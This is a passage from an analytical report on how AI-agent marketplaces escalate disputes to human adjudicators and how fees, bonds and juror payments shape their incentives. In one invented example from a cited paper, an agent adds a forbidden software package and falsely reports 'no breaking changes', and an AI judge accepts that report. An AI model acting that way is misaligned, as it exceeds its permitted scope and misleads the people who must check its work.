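
If *c* is $50, people would have to be right 5 percentage points more often than the AI panel to justify hearing a $1,000 case, 20 points more often for the $250 hotel, and 83 points more often for the $60 coffee list. A single value limit works well if the difference in accuracy is about the same in every case, which it probably isn't. Suppose the AI panel would get the Portland hotel case wrong 40% of the time and people 15% of the time. A human hearing would save $62.50 on average, more than it costs. In the dispute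 over duplicate rows, the error rates might be 1% and 0.5%, which makes a human hearing worth only $25. Yet Stone's rule sends the duplicate rows to people and the hotel to the AI panel. These error rates are invented, but not extreme.

The precedent rule strengthens the argument for having a person hear the Portland dispute. Stone intends the decision to guide later panels whenever a brief leaves out part of a location, so a poor decision over $250 could affect thousands of other bookings. A marketplace could keep the value limit and also send the first dispute of each new type to human adjudicators.

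Stone lists the tier limits among seven questions for a 90-day trial before launch, and proposes testing them by how often principals file claims. If principals dispute more than 5% of transactions or fewer than 0.05%, the marketplace should adjust its fees. The dispute rate could show whether claims are too cheap or too expensive, but not whether AI panels decide $900 disputes correctly. Checking that would require people to decide a sample of the same cases.

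### Asking the challenger to risk money

Another approach lets the objecting party decide whether to escalate. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a paper from Google DeepMind, a buyer who disputes the work must post a bond that matches the seller's stake. Escalation does not depend directly on the price of the job, so a buyer with a strong case over a small sum can get a hearing. However, the panel may consist of AI agents, so a buyer who posts the bond may still not get a human adjudicator.

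The size of the bond determines which buyers will object. Let *V* be the price, *B* the bond and *p* the buyer's own estimate of its chance of winning. If a winning buyer recovers the price and a losing buyer forfeits the bond, a challenge is worth making when *pV* > (1 − *p*)*B*, which is the same as

*p* > *B*/(*V* + *B*).

If the seller of the $60 coffee list had staked $60, the coffee firm would need a better than even chance of winning. A $20 stake would lower the required chance to 25%, and a $180 stake would raise it to 75%. With Stone's 10% fee, the required chance is only about 9%, so many more weak claims would get through.

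Large stakes may deter sellers from cheating, but requiring buyers to match them makes it riskier for an honest buyer to report a cheat. The risk is greatest in close disputes, where even a buyer who is right can't be confident of winning. A marketplace could reduce this risk by letting the buyer post less than the seller did.

A bond at least limits the number of cases. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns of "alarm fatigue", in which people who receive too many requests for review begin to approve them without checking them properly. The paper recommends letting routine work through and asking for a person's attention, or a written justification, when uncertainty is high. A buyer who posts a bond presumably believes that something is wrong, though the bond doesn't measure uncertainty directly.

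### Sending uncertain cases to a person

In De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan's protocol, several checkers examine the same work. They include simple programs, AI judges and sometimes people, and each returns a verdict, a confidence level and a list of the evidence it used. If the panel's combined confidence stays below a threshold that the parties set in advance, the case goes to a human arbiter. The arbiter's verdict counts as one more vote and doesn't override the others.

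Adding one human vote may have little effect. If five equally weighted checkers have split 3–2, a person's vote can make it 4–2 or 3–3 but can't reverse the result. The protocol's standard rule weights each checker by its past reliability, so a person with a good record could count for more. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan let each marketplace decide how to calculate these weights. If the weights are close to equal, the marketplace pays for human judgment on its hardest cases, but the automatic checkers that couldn't settle those cases can still outvote the person.

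The rules on evidence may further reduce the person's influence. The protocol ranks evidence from self-reports, which are an agent's unsupported word, up to mathematical proofs. The parties set a minimum rank, and any checker that relied on even one item below it loses its vote. This works well against an AI judge that accepts whatever the seller's agent tells it. But in the coffee case, an adjudicator would want to ask the seller why it counted a café with a house roast as a roaster. The answer would probably rank as a self-report, and an adjudicator who relied on it could lose their vote. Lowering the minimum would let the adjudicator use the answer, but it would also let the AI judge vote based on the agent's unsupported claims.

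The paper's main example, an invented one, shows a person making a mistake. A company pays $1,500 for an agent to fix a bug that charges customers twice, and forbids new outside code without approval. The agent fixes the bug but adds an unapproved software package, and reports that there were "no breaking changes". Six checkers examine the work:

- A program that checks for new packages fails it.
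- Three other automated checks pass it.
- An AI judge believes the agent's report and passes it, but relied on evidence below the minimum and loses its vote.
- A human engineer reads the changes, doesn't mention the new package and passes it with a confidence of 0.85.

The protocol releases $1,300 and withholds $200 for removing the package. That seems fair, but it doesn't clearly follow from the stated rule, which is a weighted majority. Four checkers passed the work and one failed it, and the example gives no weights that would explain why the one failure prevailed. The better explanation is that the checkers were answering different questions. Passing votes on the tests or the agent's authority have no bearing on whether it added a package. A marketplace that adds a human vote has to specify which question the person is answering, or votes on other questions could override a correct objection.

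Low confidence is also an imperfect signal that a case needs a person. Escalating only the questions on which Kota's models disagreed would have missed 114 of the 203 errors, because the models were unanimous on those. Escalating unanimous answers with low confidence as well would have caught some of these, since unanimous answers were wrong far more often when confidence was low.

De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan have another route to a person, which they fix before the work starts. They give each job a risk score based on six things:

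- how much authority the agent has
- the money at stake
- how ambiguous the task is
- whether anyone can undo the agent's actions
- the agent's history
- how sensitive the field is, with medicine and law scoring high

The score places the job in one of four bands, and only the top band includes a human arbiter from the start. This suits the Portland brief better than a value limit does, because a missing state should raise the score for ambiguity. But the suggested formula is a weighted sum, so low scores on other factors can offset a high one. If each factor runs from 0 to 1 with equal weight, a brief that scores 1 for ambiguity and 0.1 on the other five factors averages 0.25, the same as a perfectly clear brief that scores 0.3 on those five. Someone must also notice the ambiguity in advance, and the best model in Wen and colleagues' test picked out future disputes only slightly better than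 chance.

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) uses no escalation trigger in its AI-assisted construction cases. Law360 describes an "AI Arbitrator" that the AAA and its international division launched in late 2025 for disputes worth up to $25,000 that the parties argue entirely on paper. The software assesses the claims and drafts the award, and a human arbitrator approves or revises every decision, so a confidence score cannot keep a bad draft from human review. But an arbitrator who sees a long run of sound drafts may stop reading them closely, a weakness that *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes.

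### Cases that arrive without a complaint

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) describes a marketplace in which agents vote on the rules for their work, software enforces the rules and people judge disputes. The system first checks work that has one right answer by comparing hashes. For high-value tasks, several agents repeat the work and the system compares their results. If someone still contests the output, the case goes to human adjudicators.

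Having several agents repeat the work is a better check on a calculation than on the coffee list. Five agents searching Instagram for roasters would return five different lists, and two honest lists might share few accounts. If all five lists included cafés, that would show that the agents read the brief the same way, but the buyer might still have meant something else.

A case can also reach human adjudicators without a buyer or seller raising it. A monitoring program uses two separate models to score how far each agent's behaviour differs from its usual pattern. If the difference is large enough, the program freezes the agent's work and alerts a human panel. The panel has at least five members, and Ruan and Zhang recommend seven. It can lift the freeze or penalise the agent's human owner.

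This route could catch problems that a buyer cannot see, such as an agent that starts copying a client's files. It would do little for the coffee firm, because an agent that always pads its lists with cafés would show no change in behaviour. Monitoring might also freeze the work of an honest agent that took an unfamiliar kind of job. A monitoring program also creates cases faster than the human panel can hear them.

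The experiment Ruan and Zhang designed can't show how well human adjudication works. It compares four versions of the marketplace with 200 agents each, and only the full version includes adjudication, which is simulated. That version also introduces economic incentives, so even a clear improvement would not show how much the adjudicators contributed.

### What services offer now

Several companies advertise dispute resolution for agents, with rules for involving people that resemble the ones above. Their websites show what they plan or promise, but none of the companies described here publishes how many real disputes a person has decided.

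According to Arbitova's *The arbiter*, Anthropic's model Claude reads the job terms, the delivered work and the buyer's complaint, then proposes a split of the money and gives a confidence score. If the score is below 0.85, a human reviewer must look at the case before any money moves. The company aims to finish within 72 hours and promises to publish its reasoning for each case.

It is hard to know how many mistakes the 0.85 threshold would catch. The practitioner's judge in the *RFC* thread had a confidence of 0.9 in verdicts that later flipped, so those verdicts would have cleared the threshold without any person seeing the cases. The company could test this by also sending people a random sample of high-confidence cases.

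The service runs only on a testnet, a practice blockchain where the money has no value, and Arbitova says its process "has not yet seen real disputes". A version of Arbitova's *System Architecture* stored in June 2026 listed the real-money release as "Not deployed" and the outside security audit as "Not started".

ArbitrateX advertises a ruling from Claude in under 60 seconds. It says human arbitrators handle ambiguous cases and disputes over $500, with a target of three hours. The Portland booking would fall below $500 but could still reach a person as an ambiguous case, which improves on Stone's rule. ArbitrateX doesn't explain on its website who decides that a case is ambiguous.

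Access to a person also depends on the customer's subscription. The $49 monthly plan covers "AI adjudication only", and the $199 plan lists human escalation. It is unclear what happens to a $600 dispute on the cheaper plan, or to a dispute between a buyer and seller on different plans. The website invites customers to sign up but gives no case numbers or other proof that anyone has used the service.

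Abba Baba has published two incompatible descriptions of its procedure. In an announcement, the company says that a program handles the clear cases and the model Claude Haiku decides the ambiguous ones. If the model fails or isn't confident enough, an administrator rules. The company describes this as having "no human arbitrator", which is true only when the software settles the dispute. But *Dispute Resolution*, a page of the company's documentation, says that a human safety team reviews every dispute during the beta phase.

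The company may have moved from human review to an AI resolver, but neither page is dated, so the order is unclear. The announcement mentions only one earlier system, voting by other users, which the company dropped because it took 48 hours and participants could manipulate it. The AI resolver runs on a testnet, and neither page gives the number of cases handled.

The two pages also give very different dispute windows. The documentation gives the buyer 24 hours to object. The announcement sets a default of five minutes, though a marketplace can set a longer window, and starts the automatic check five seconds after a buyer opens a dispute. Five minutes might be enough for an agent to check whether a file is empty. But the coffee firm found its problem by reading the rows, and with a five-minute window the seller would probably have received the $60 before the firm found it.

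The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026) reports that 27 companies launched Internet Court in July as an open standard that combines payment, escrow and dispute resolution. The launch shows that larger companies also want a shared procedure, but it provides no evidence about the quality of any rulings.

Circle, which issues the dollar-backed digital currency USDC, plans to use both people and AI to settle payment disputes on its blockchain, Arc. In an interview published in October 2026, its chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, described AI jurors or arbitrators working alongside human arbitrators to decide whether an agent's work had earned its payment. EconoTimes' *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes* says he did not present this as an available service. The article doesn't explain what would send a case to a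 human arbitrator, or whether the human could overrule the AI.

Circle was still developing its wider plans for agents in November. According to EconoTimes' *Circle Launches Managed Payments and Expands AI Agent Marketplace*, these include identity checks and records of agents' activity and what users have authorised. Arc has also published a guide to hiring agents through ERC-8183, which uses a single evaluator.

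## What does human adjudication cost, and who pays?

If *n<sub>i</sub>* cases reach tier *i*, and handling one there costs *c<sub>i</sub>*, a marketplace's total bill for disputes is

*C* = Σ *n<sub>i</sub>c<sub>i</sub>*.

A case that goes from software to an AI panel and then to people adds to the bill at every tier. In an invented example, a marketplace handles 100,000 jobs at $20 each, and 2,000 of them end in a dispute:

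| Tier | Cases | Cost per case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks | 2,000 | $0.05 | $100 |
| AI panel | 400 | $1 | $400 |
| Human panel | 100 | $45 | $4,500 |

The total is $5,000, or 5 cents a job. People hear 5% of the disputes but account for 90% of the bill. Doubling their share of disputes to 10% would raise the bill to $9,500, while doubling the number of AI panels would add $400.

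The $45 would pay three people for half an hour each at $30 an hour. The American Arbitration Association's *Consumer Arbitration Rules and Mediation Procedures Administrative Fee Schedule* (2026) sets a rate of $300 an hour for arbitrators. At that rate, the same panel would cost $450 and the total bill would be $45,500, or about 46 cents a job. A marketplace could probably still afford that if it spread the cost over every job. But hardly anyone would pay even $45 to dispute a single $20 job, so people will review small disputes only if someone else pays most of the cost.

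### Four ways to pay

| Who pays | Weak claims | Small honest claims | Adjudicator's independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filer, win or lose | Fewer | Fewer, because even a winner loses the fee | At risk, since more filings bring more income |
| The loser | Fewer | Safe if the case is strong, risky if it is close | Good, if both sides can pay |
| Both sides, win or lose | Fewer | Fewer, and either side can use the cost as a threat | Good within a case, though frequent customers may matter more |
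| The marketplace, through a levy on all jobs | More | More | At risk if the marketplace wants to please its largest customers |

Of these options, only a levy makes a $20 dispute free to bring. In the invented example, a 1% levy would raise $20,000, enough to pay for the software and 433 human panels. But free filing encourages weak claims, and agents make this worse because they can write a complaint in seconds, removing the effort that holds people back.

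A marketplace could combine a levy with a small deposit that only the loser forfeits. If the losers of the 100 human cases each forfeited $5, the deposits would raise $500, a tenth of the bill. The levy would pay the rest, since the purpose of the deposit would be to make people think before filing.

In American consumer arbitration, the business pays most of the cost, whoever wins. Under the AAA's schedule, an individual pays $225 to file. The business pays $375, plus the arbitrator's hourly rate and $1,400 for case management. The *Consumer Fee Schedule* (2026) of NAM, another American provider, has the same $225 filing fee and charges the business $385 for administration. This opens arbitration to people who could not otherwise afford it, but it also lets them use the fees to press companies to settle. According to Morrison Foerster's *Time to Update Your Terms*, law firms filed claims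 in bulk, and companies often found it far cheaper to settle a meritless claim than to pay the fees. The AAA and another provider, JAMS, have since replaced per-case filing fees in mass arbitrations with a single filing fee. A marketplace that charged sellers for every complaint would invite the same tactic from buyers' agents.

### When is a claim worth filing?

If a winner recovers the filing fee and a loser forfeits it, the fee works like the challenger's bond described earlier. For a fee *F* and a sum at stake *V*, filing pays on average when the chance of winning, *p*, satisfies

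*p* > *F*/(*V* + *F*).

The fee for the human tier in Stone's draft is 10% of the job's value, with a minimum of $50 and a maximum of $1,000. A buyer with a $2,000 claim pays $200 and needs about a 9% chance of winning to break even. The coffee firm, with $60 at stake, pays $50 and needs a 45% chance. A buyer with a $50,000 claim pays the maximum of $1,000 and needs only a 2% chance. The minimum and maximum therefore discourage small claims most and large claims least, although a baseless large claim does more harm.

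Even a 10% fee may not stop baseless claims if panels make mistakes. If a panel wrongly sides with the buyer 15% of the time, a buyer who files a baseless $2,000 claim wins $300 and forfeits $170 in fees on average, for a net gain of $130. Stone also suggests limiting each principal's disputes to 0.5% of its transactions over the past 30 days. Taken literally, this would bar any firm with fewer than 200 transactions in that period from filing a dispute, so the coffee firm could not dispute its one bad list.

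Stone's refund rules soften the fee for some losers:

| What happens to the claim | Share of the fee the filer gets back |
|---|---|
| The filer wins | 100% |
| The filer withdraws before the evidence stage | 75% |
| The filer loses but brought new evidence | 50% |
| The filer withdraws once the evidence stage has begun | 25% |
| The filer loses a frivolous claim | 0% |

With new evidence, the coffee firm would risk only $25, and the chance it needs would fall from 45% to 29%. That is a sensible allowance for honest mistakes. The rule on late withdrawal is harder to justify. Suppose a buyer with a $2,000 claim submits new evidence, then realises from the seller's reply that the seller is right. Withdrawing now costs $150, while continuing and losing costs $100, and the panel might mistakenly rule for the buyer. The buyer therefore does better by continuing with a case they no longer believe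 in, and the marketplace pays for an unnecessary hearing. Returning more of the fee on a late withdrawal than on a loss would fix this.

### Paying Stone's arbitrators

The draft sets arbitrators' compensation at 2% of the transaction's value, with a minimum of 50 cents. On a $1,500 job, that is $30. The draft does not specify whether the arbitrators share this or each receive the full amount. If they share it, three arbitrators would get $10 each, and five would get $6 each. At the AAA's rate, $30 pays for six minutes of one arbitrator's time, and the job would have to be worth $15,000 to cover an hour.

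On small jobs, the fee to start a case is much larger than the arbitrators' pay. If the coffee dispute went to the human tier, the firm would put down $50 to start the case, and the arbitrators would get 2% of the job's price, or $1.20. They are unlikely to read much of the café profiles for that amount.

A larger problem is where the money comes from. Stone has the arbitrators paid "from the losing party's escrow", but in an ordinary job the only money in escrow is the price the buyer deposited, and the winner is entitled to it. When the buyer of a $1,500 job wins a full refund, the seller has nothing in escrow to take. If the arbitrators' $30 comes out of the deposit anyway, the buyer gets back only $1,470 and has paid for the arbitration despite winning. Likewise, if the seller wins, the $30 comes out of the seller's payment.

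Forfeited filing fees, which the draft allows to fund the arbitrator pool, could fill the gap. Where the fee is exactly 10% of the price, the forfeits cover the arbitrators' 2% if at least one filer in five loses and forfeits the whole fee, or at least two in five if losers forfeit half. But a pool with no other income would earn money only when filers lost, so the arbitrators as a group would have a reason to reject good claims. A levy on all jobs or a deposit from the seller would avoid this.

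### Making both sides put up money

*An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (Schwartzbach, 2020) proposes a contract that deals with the empty escrow by requiring a wager from each side. The buyer first puts the price in escrow. If the goods or services don't arrive, the buyer opens a dispute by adding a wager. If the seller gives up, the buyer recovers everything and nobody has to pay an arbiter. If the seller matches the wager, an arbiter hears the case. The winner gets the price and its own wager, and the loser's wager pays the arbiter.

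The size of the wager has to satisfy two conditions. Let *W* be the wager, *V* the price and *e* the highest rate at which the parties think the arbiter makes mistakes. An honest seller should be willing to fight a false complaint, which requires (1 − *e*)*V* > *eW*. A cheating seller should prefer to give up, which requires *eV* < (1 − *e*)*W*. Together, these give

*Ve*/(1 − *e*) < *W* < *V*(1 − *e*)/*e*.

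If the arbiter is right more often than wrong, a wager equal to the price meets both conditions. For the $60 coffee list, the wager can be between $15 and $240 if the arbiter is wrong 20% of the time, and between $40 and $90 if it is wrong 40% of the time. A less accurate arbiter leaves less room to set a wager that covers the cost of arbitration.

In the invented marketplace, a human panel costs $45, more than twice the price of a $20 job. Under the formula, a $45 wager on that job would still satisfy both conditions if the panel erred less than about 31% of the time. Honest parties would usually get their wagers back, and most cheats would give up before anyone had to hire a panel.

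In Schwartzbach's model, one side is cheating and knows it. But the seller in the coffee case may sincerely believe that a café with a house roast is a roaster, and would then match the wager. Many other sellers would do the same in disputes about what a brief meant. These disputes are the most likely to need a person, so the threat of losing a wager would prevent fewer hearings than it does in the model. The model also requires both sides to have the cash, so a small seller that can't find another $45 loses by default, however good its work was.

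### What freelance platforms charge

No agent marketplace has published what its human rulings cost, but freelance marketplaces have charged for such rulings for years. Freelancer, one of the largest, comes close to making the loser pay. Either side can move a dispute to paid arbitration after four days, or after 14 if the worker filed it. The fee is $5 or 5% of the disputed payment, whichever is greater. The other side then has four days to pay the same fee, and loses the case if it doesn't. Once both have paid, Freelancer's staff make a final decision, according to the company's *Dispute Resolution Service*, and the winner gets the fee back.

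On these terms, the coffee firm would need only an 8% chance of winning for a claim to be worthwhile, compared with 45% under Stone's human tier. The deadline is harsher, because a seller whose agent overlooked the request for $5 would lose the whole $60 without anyone reading the list.

Upwork, another large freelance site, begins with a free, non-binding recommendation from its own staff. According to its *Upwork Dispute Process Demystified*, this usually takes two business days, and staff don't consider "subjective feedback about work quality". A side that disagrees can ask for binding arbitration by an outside company, Brief. The two sides split the fee evenly in most cases, and Upwork contributes on contracts above $20,000, according to its help page on arbitration, which doesn't list the price. GigRadar, a company that sells services to agencies on Upwork, says the fee is $675 for claims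 under $20,000, or $337.50 a side.

A fee of that size determines the outcome of small disputes. In the coffee case, neither side would sensibly spend $337.50 over $60. If neither pays, the money in escrow goes back to the buyer, so the coffee firm would get its $60 without anyone ruling on the cafés. In a forum thread, *Dispute arbitration, where Freelancers lose*, a worker named Federico D described how a client could exploit this by refusing to pay for any job worth less than the fee, which was then $291. Another worker, Sandeep K (2020), faced that fee in a dispute over $119 and saw no option but to refund the client.

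Workers can still put pressure on clients, because if only one side pays the $337.50 fee, Upwork gives that side the money in escrow. A worker can pay first, and the client must then decide whether contesting $119 is worth paying the same fee. Upwork's guidance doesn't explain whether the worker gets the fee back if the client doesn't pay. If not, a worker who recovers $119 this way ends up $218.50 poorer, and a client who knows this can ignore the threat.

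GigRadar reports that the total arbitration fee fell from $875 to $675 when Upwork changed arbitration companies in 2024. But small claims became more expensive to bring. Each side's share rose from $291 to $337.50, presumably because Upwork no longer pays a third of the fee.

Smaller platforms charge less. Hourspent's *Raising and settling disputes* sets a non-refundable $10 fee, which it waives for members on some paid plans. Workana's *What is arbitration and how can it be resolved?* also sets a $10 fee, which it refunds only if the side that paid wins the whole sum. If the project is worth $30 or less, Workana's software splits the money equally and no person decides the case.

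That rule would cover every job in the invented marketplace and remove the $4,500 cost of human panels. It would also let a buyer get good work for half price by complaining, and let a seller keep half the price of bad work. Workana threatens to close accounts that abuse the process with missing or fake deliverables, but someone has to inspect the deliverables to detect the abuse. The rule may work where people hire one another for a few projects a year, but it suits agents poorly because they could exploit it thousands of times.

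### How small can a claim be?

To compare these services, suppose that a party has a 70% chance of winning its full claim. If the winner recovers the fee, the claim must exceed 0.43 times the fee to be worth bringing. If the party pays the fee whether it wins or loses, the claim must exceed 1.43 times the fee.

| Service | Fee for the party bringing the case | Does a winner get it back? | Smallest claim worth bringing | Time to a decision |
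|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancer | $5 minimum | Yes | $2 | Not published |
| Stone's human tier (draft) | $50 minimum | Yes | $21 | 24 hours (target) |
| Workana | $10 | Only after a complete win | Just over $30, since software splits smaller sums | Not published |
| AAA, claim by a consumer | $225 | Usually not | $321 | 60 to 75 days |
| Upwork | $337.50 | Upwork mentions no refund | $482 | About 30 days |

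These minimums leave out the time spent collecting evidence, which for a person would easily be worth more than Freelancer's $5. The AAA time comes from Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* and applies to small cases that the parties argue in writing.

Disputes between businesses, the only kind that Stone's draft covers for now, cost more. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) charges $950 to file a claim under $75,000 and another $825 later, not including the arbitrator's pay (*Commercial Arbitration Rules and Mediation Procedures Administrative Fee Schedules*, 2025). IAALS, a legal research institute at the University of Denver, says the AAA's expedited business cases take 120 to 135 days from start to decision. The World Intellectual Property Organization charges $22,000 for an expedited arbitration of any dispute up to $2.5 million.

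AI assistance may lower these figures, but not to the level of a $60 job. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) advertises savings of 35% to 45% and decisions 20% to 25% sooner in AI-assisted construction cases on its *AI Arbitrator* page. According to Akin Gump, the AAA projects that decision times will fall from 60–75 days to 30–45 days, a cut of 40% to 50%, which is twice the advertised speed-up. Quinn Emanuel (2026), a law firm, reported that the service had not issued any awards by March 2026, so the early figures came from trials.

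The escrow also has to last longer than these waits. A marketplace that used ERC-8183 and sent disputes to Upwork's arbitrators would need an expiry date more than a month after delivery, or the buyer could win by waiting for the automatic refund. Stone's human tier holds the money for 21 days, which is too short for any of the paid arbitrations in the table whose times are known.

A claim can be worth bringing even when deciding it costs more than the amount in dispute. A consumer with a $400 claim pays the AAA $225. If the arbitrator spends two hours on the papers, the business pays $2,375, bringing the total to $2,600. The earlier test weighs a hearing's extra cost against the wrong payments it prevents. By that test, a $45 human panel that is right 20 percentage points more often than an AI panel is worth its cost for claims above about $225. With the same gain in accuracy, the threshold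 is about $3,400 for Upwork's $675 arbitration, $13,000 for the AAA's $2,600 case and $110,000 for a WIPO case.

By that test, the invented marketplace shouldn't use human panels. Each hearing of a $20 dispute costs $45 and prevents an average of $4 in wrong payments, so the marketplace spends $4,500 on 100 hearings to save $400. To break even, the hearings would have to produce another $4,100 in benefits, by discouraging cheating in the 98,000 undisputed jobs or by showing where the AI panels go wrong. That is about 4 cents per undisputed job, which a marketplace might reasonably pay for those benefits.

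## How must adjudicators be paid if they are to study the evidence?

The invented marketplace's $45 panel pays three people $15 each to spend half an hour on the evidence, which is $30 an hour. Nobody watches them read it or has an answer key to check their rulings against. An adjudicator who doesn't care who wins can pick a side in one minute and collect the same $15, and would earn $900 an hour by guessing continuously.

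A fixed fee per case rewards speed. A monthly retainer removes the reason to hurry, but an adjudicator who guesses still receives the full amount. Hourly pay is common in commercial arbitration. The *Arbitration Timeline Infographic* (2025) from ADR Services, an arbitration provider, lists arbitrators' fees for preparation, hearing time, research and drafting the award. An arbitrator paid by the hour has no reason to skip the evidence but may take longer than the case needs, and one who works unobserved could bill for an hour after reading for five minutes.

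Professional arbitrators also have reputations to protect, unlike anonymous jurors known only by a blockchain address. *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum* (Gangemi and Manzano Kharman, 2023) proposes rewarding good jurors with reputation tokens instead of money. Kleros and most similar services use coherence payments, which go only to jurors who vote with the final majority. The others may lose some of their stake.

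The case for coherence payments rests on the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that people who can't communicate tend to choose whatever they expect the others to choose. If jurors read the same evidence separately, the correct answer should be the easiest one for them to agree on. A juror therefore has a reason to read the evidence, but only if the others read it too.

### How much effort a bonus buys

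Caragiannis and Schwartzbach (2022), in *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors*, modelled jurors who care only about money. A case has two possible answers, one of which is true, and the majority decides. Each juror chooses an amount of effort *x*, which costs them *x*, and forms an opinion that is correct with probability *f*(*x*). With no effort, the opinion is a coin toss. For a well-informed juror, the paper's main example is

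*f*(*x*) = 1 − *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>/2,

so accuracy rises quickly at first and then levels off.

Let *Q* be the extra pay that a juror expects from voting for the true answer instead of the false one. The juror keeps working until one more unit of effort would add only 1 to their expected pay, which happens when

*f*′(*x*)*Q* = (*e*<sup>−*x*</sup>/2)*Q* = 1.

The solution is *x* = ln(*Q*/2). This is positive only if *Q* is greater than 2, so a smaller reward buys no effort at all. Above that point, the juror's accuracy is 1 − 1/*Q*. To put this in dollars, suppose that one unit of effort is ten minutes' work at $30 an hour, or $5:

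| Extra expected pay for a true vote | *Q* | Time spent | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 2 | None | 50% |
| $20 | 4 | 7 minutes | 75% |
| $40 | 8 | 14 minutes | 87.5% |
| $100 | 20 | 23 minutes | 95% |

Each doubling of the reward halves the error rate. A fee that jurors get whichever way they vote makes *Q* zero, however large the fee is.

### When the other jurors guess

When the true answer is unknown, a marketplace can reward correct votes only indirectly, by paying jurors whose votes match other jurors' votes. *Q* therefore depends on what the other jurors do.

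Take a panel of three, and let *q* be the chance that each of the other two votes for the truth. If those two split, the juror is in the majority either way, so the vote affects the juror's pay only when the other two agree. They agree on the truth with probability *q*² and on the error with probability (1 − *q*)². Let *G* be the difference between what a juror gets when the panel is unanimous and what they get as the lone dissenter. Then

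*Q* = *G*(*q*² − (1 − *q*)²) = *G*(2*q* − 1).

If the other jurors guess, *q* is one half and *Q* is zero, whatever the size of *G*, so a juror gains nothing by studying the evidence. Caragiannis and Schwartzbach prove that, for juries of any size and under every payment rule, it is an equilibrium for nobody to make any effort, meaning that no juror can do better by changing only their own behaviour.

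Reading the evidence can also be an equilibrium if the pay is high enough. For three well-informed jurors, combining the two formulas gives a minimum *G* of 8 units, or $40. The marketplace's $15 fee is too small, even if only the majority gets it, but adding a $30 penalty for the minority raises *G* to $45. Each juror then spends about 11 minutes on the case and is right 83% of the time, and the majority is right 93% of the time.

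Those jurors would still earn slightly more if they all guessed instead of reading the evidence. Each averages $3.26 a case by working, after subtracting the value of their time, and $3.75 by guessing. If all three always voted for the buyer, each would get the full $15 without doing any work.

*Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance* (Beccuti and Schneider, 2026) describes a similar conflict of interest among paid representatives who vote on blockchain proposals. In its model, representatives who put in more effort also gain more voting weight. In an example with three representatives, where only the winning side shares the budget, one equilibrium gives the right decision 91% of the time and another 86%. Average pay is the same in both, but all the representatives prefer the less accurate one because they work less, which raises their net gain from 0.083 to 0.133.

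Hiring more adjudicators on a fixed budget doesn't ensure that they study the evidence. Beccuti and Schneider prove that if everyone makes the same effort, a large enough committee does no better than choosing the side that looked more likely to be right beforehand.

### When everyone is wrong together

Caragiannis and Schwartzbach's other, more surprising negative result is that for any equilibrium in which the jurors usually find the truth, there is another in which each juror votes the opposite way. The second is wrong exactly as often as the first is right. Payments depend only on which votes match, so jurors earn the same in both.

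People are unlikely to plan such a reversal, but they could drift into one by following past rulings. In the model, jurors compare their opinions with the outcomes of earlier cases, and those who usually disagreed with the outcomes start voting against their own opinion. In the same way, a court that had always treated cafés with a house roast as roasters could keep doing so even if most of its new jurors thought this was wrong.

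To avoid these results, the paper assumes that jurors are well informed on average and start by making some effort and voting honestly. It tests this in simulations with 100 jurors, usually over 50 rounds. After an honest first round, each juror saw how the others had voted and chose the level of effort and the vote that would have paid the most.

When jurors were offered a bonus for voting with the majority, outcomes were mostly random until the bonus reached about 2.5 units. Larger bonuses made the court nearly always right if most jurors were well informed, but nearly always wrong if most were misinformed, meaning that more effort took them further from the truth. When jurors made little effort in the first round, outcomes stayed mostly random even with a bonus of 3 units.

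The bonus of 2.5 units is $12.50 in the earlier example, much less than the $40 needed with a jury of three. In a jury of 100, a small lead in accuracy makes the majority almost certain to be right, so each juror can expect a correct vote to win. But 100 bonuses of $12.50 would cost $1,250.

The paper also calculates the smallest payments that would make a chosen share of correct votes an equilibrium. When the target was 75% and about half the jurors were well informed, the simulated jurors gradually stopped making an effort. The equilibrium existed but was unstable, so small departures from it grew. A marketplace that pays as little as the theory allows would therefore seriously risk ending up with jurors who guess.

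### What Accord's jurors earn

Accord, an arbitration program for the Solana blockchain, uses coherence payments with a large penalty. *Accord* (Schuh, 2026) gives the example of a client and a developer who disagree about a freelance job worth 2,000 USDC. A random draw weighted by stake selects three jurors, with a fee of 5 USDC per juror to share. They submit sealed votes before anyone reveals one, so a lazy juror can't copy the others.

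In this example, two jurors vote to refund the client and one votes to pay the developer. The two jurors in the majority split the 15 USDC in fees and get 7 each after rounding. The third juror loses 200 units of stake, and the other two get 100 each.

The court's founder may choose any token for the stake. If it is USDC, each juror in the majority gains 107 USDC and the dissenter loses 200. The three together gain only 14 USDC, because the dissenter's slashed stake goes to the other two. Over many cases, these transfers cancel out for jurors of equal ability, who earn on average just the 5 USDC fee, or slightly less because of rounding. At $30 an hour, that fee pays for ten minutes of work.

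The penalty still affects how hard they work. In the three-juror formula, *G* is the fee plus the penalty, and moving the slashed stake to the winners doesn't change it. With the same $5 unit of effort, the results are:

| Penalty | Time spent by each juror | Each juror's accuracy | Average fee minus the value of that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 USDC | None | 50% | $5 |
| 50 USDC | 14 minutes | 88% | −$2 |
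| 200 USDC | 30 minutes | 97% | −$10 |

The last two rows assume that the jurors expect one another to read the evidence, because guessing is also an equilibrium in those cases. With the 200 USDC penalty, each juror does $15 worth of work for a $5 fee. A juror who worked less would lose stake to the others, but they would all do better by not joining the court. A higher fee would fix this. With a 50 USDC penalty, an $8 fee would cover the work.

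Schuh says penalties commonly range from 2 to 10 times the fee, which here means 10 to 50 USDC. A penalty of 200 USDC is well above that range, though 200 units of a cheaper token might not be. The table's estimates also depend on the assumed cost of effort, which nobody has measured for Accord's jurors.

Large penalties help drive out weak jurors when the others are good. If the other two jurors are each right 90% of the time, a juror who is right 80% of the time loses about 11 USDC a case with the 200 USDC penalty, and a juror who guesses loses about 61 USDC. But if the other two are also guessing, none of the three loses money on average.

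### A juror who sees what the others missed

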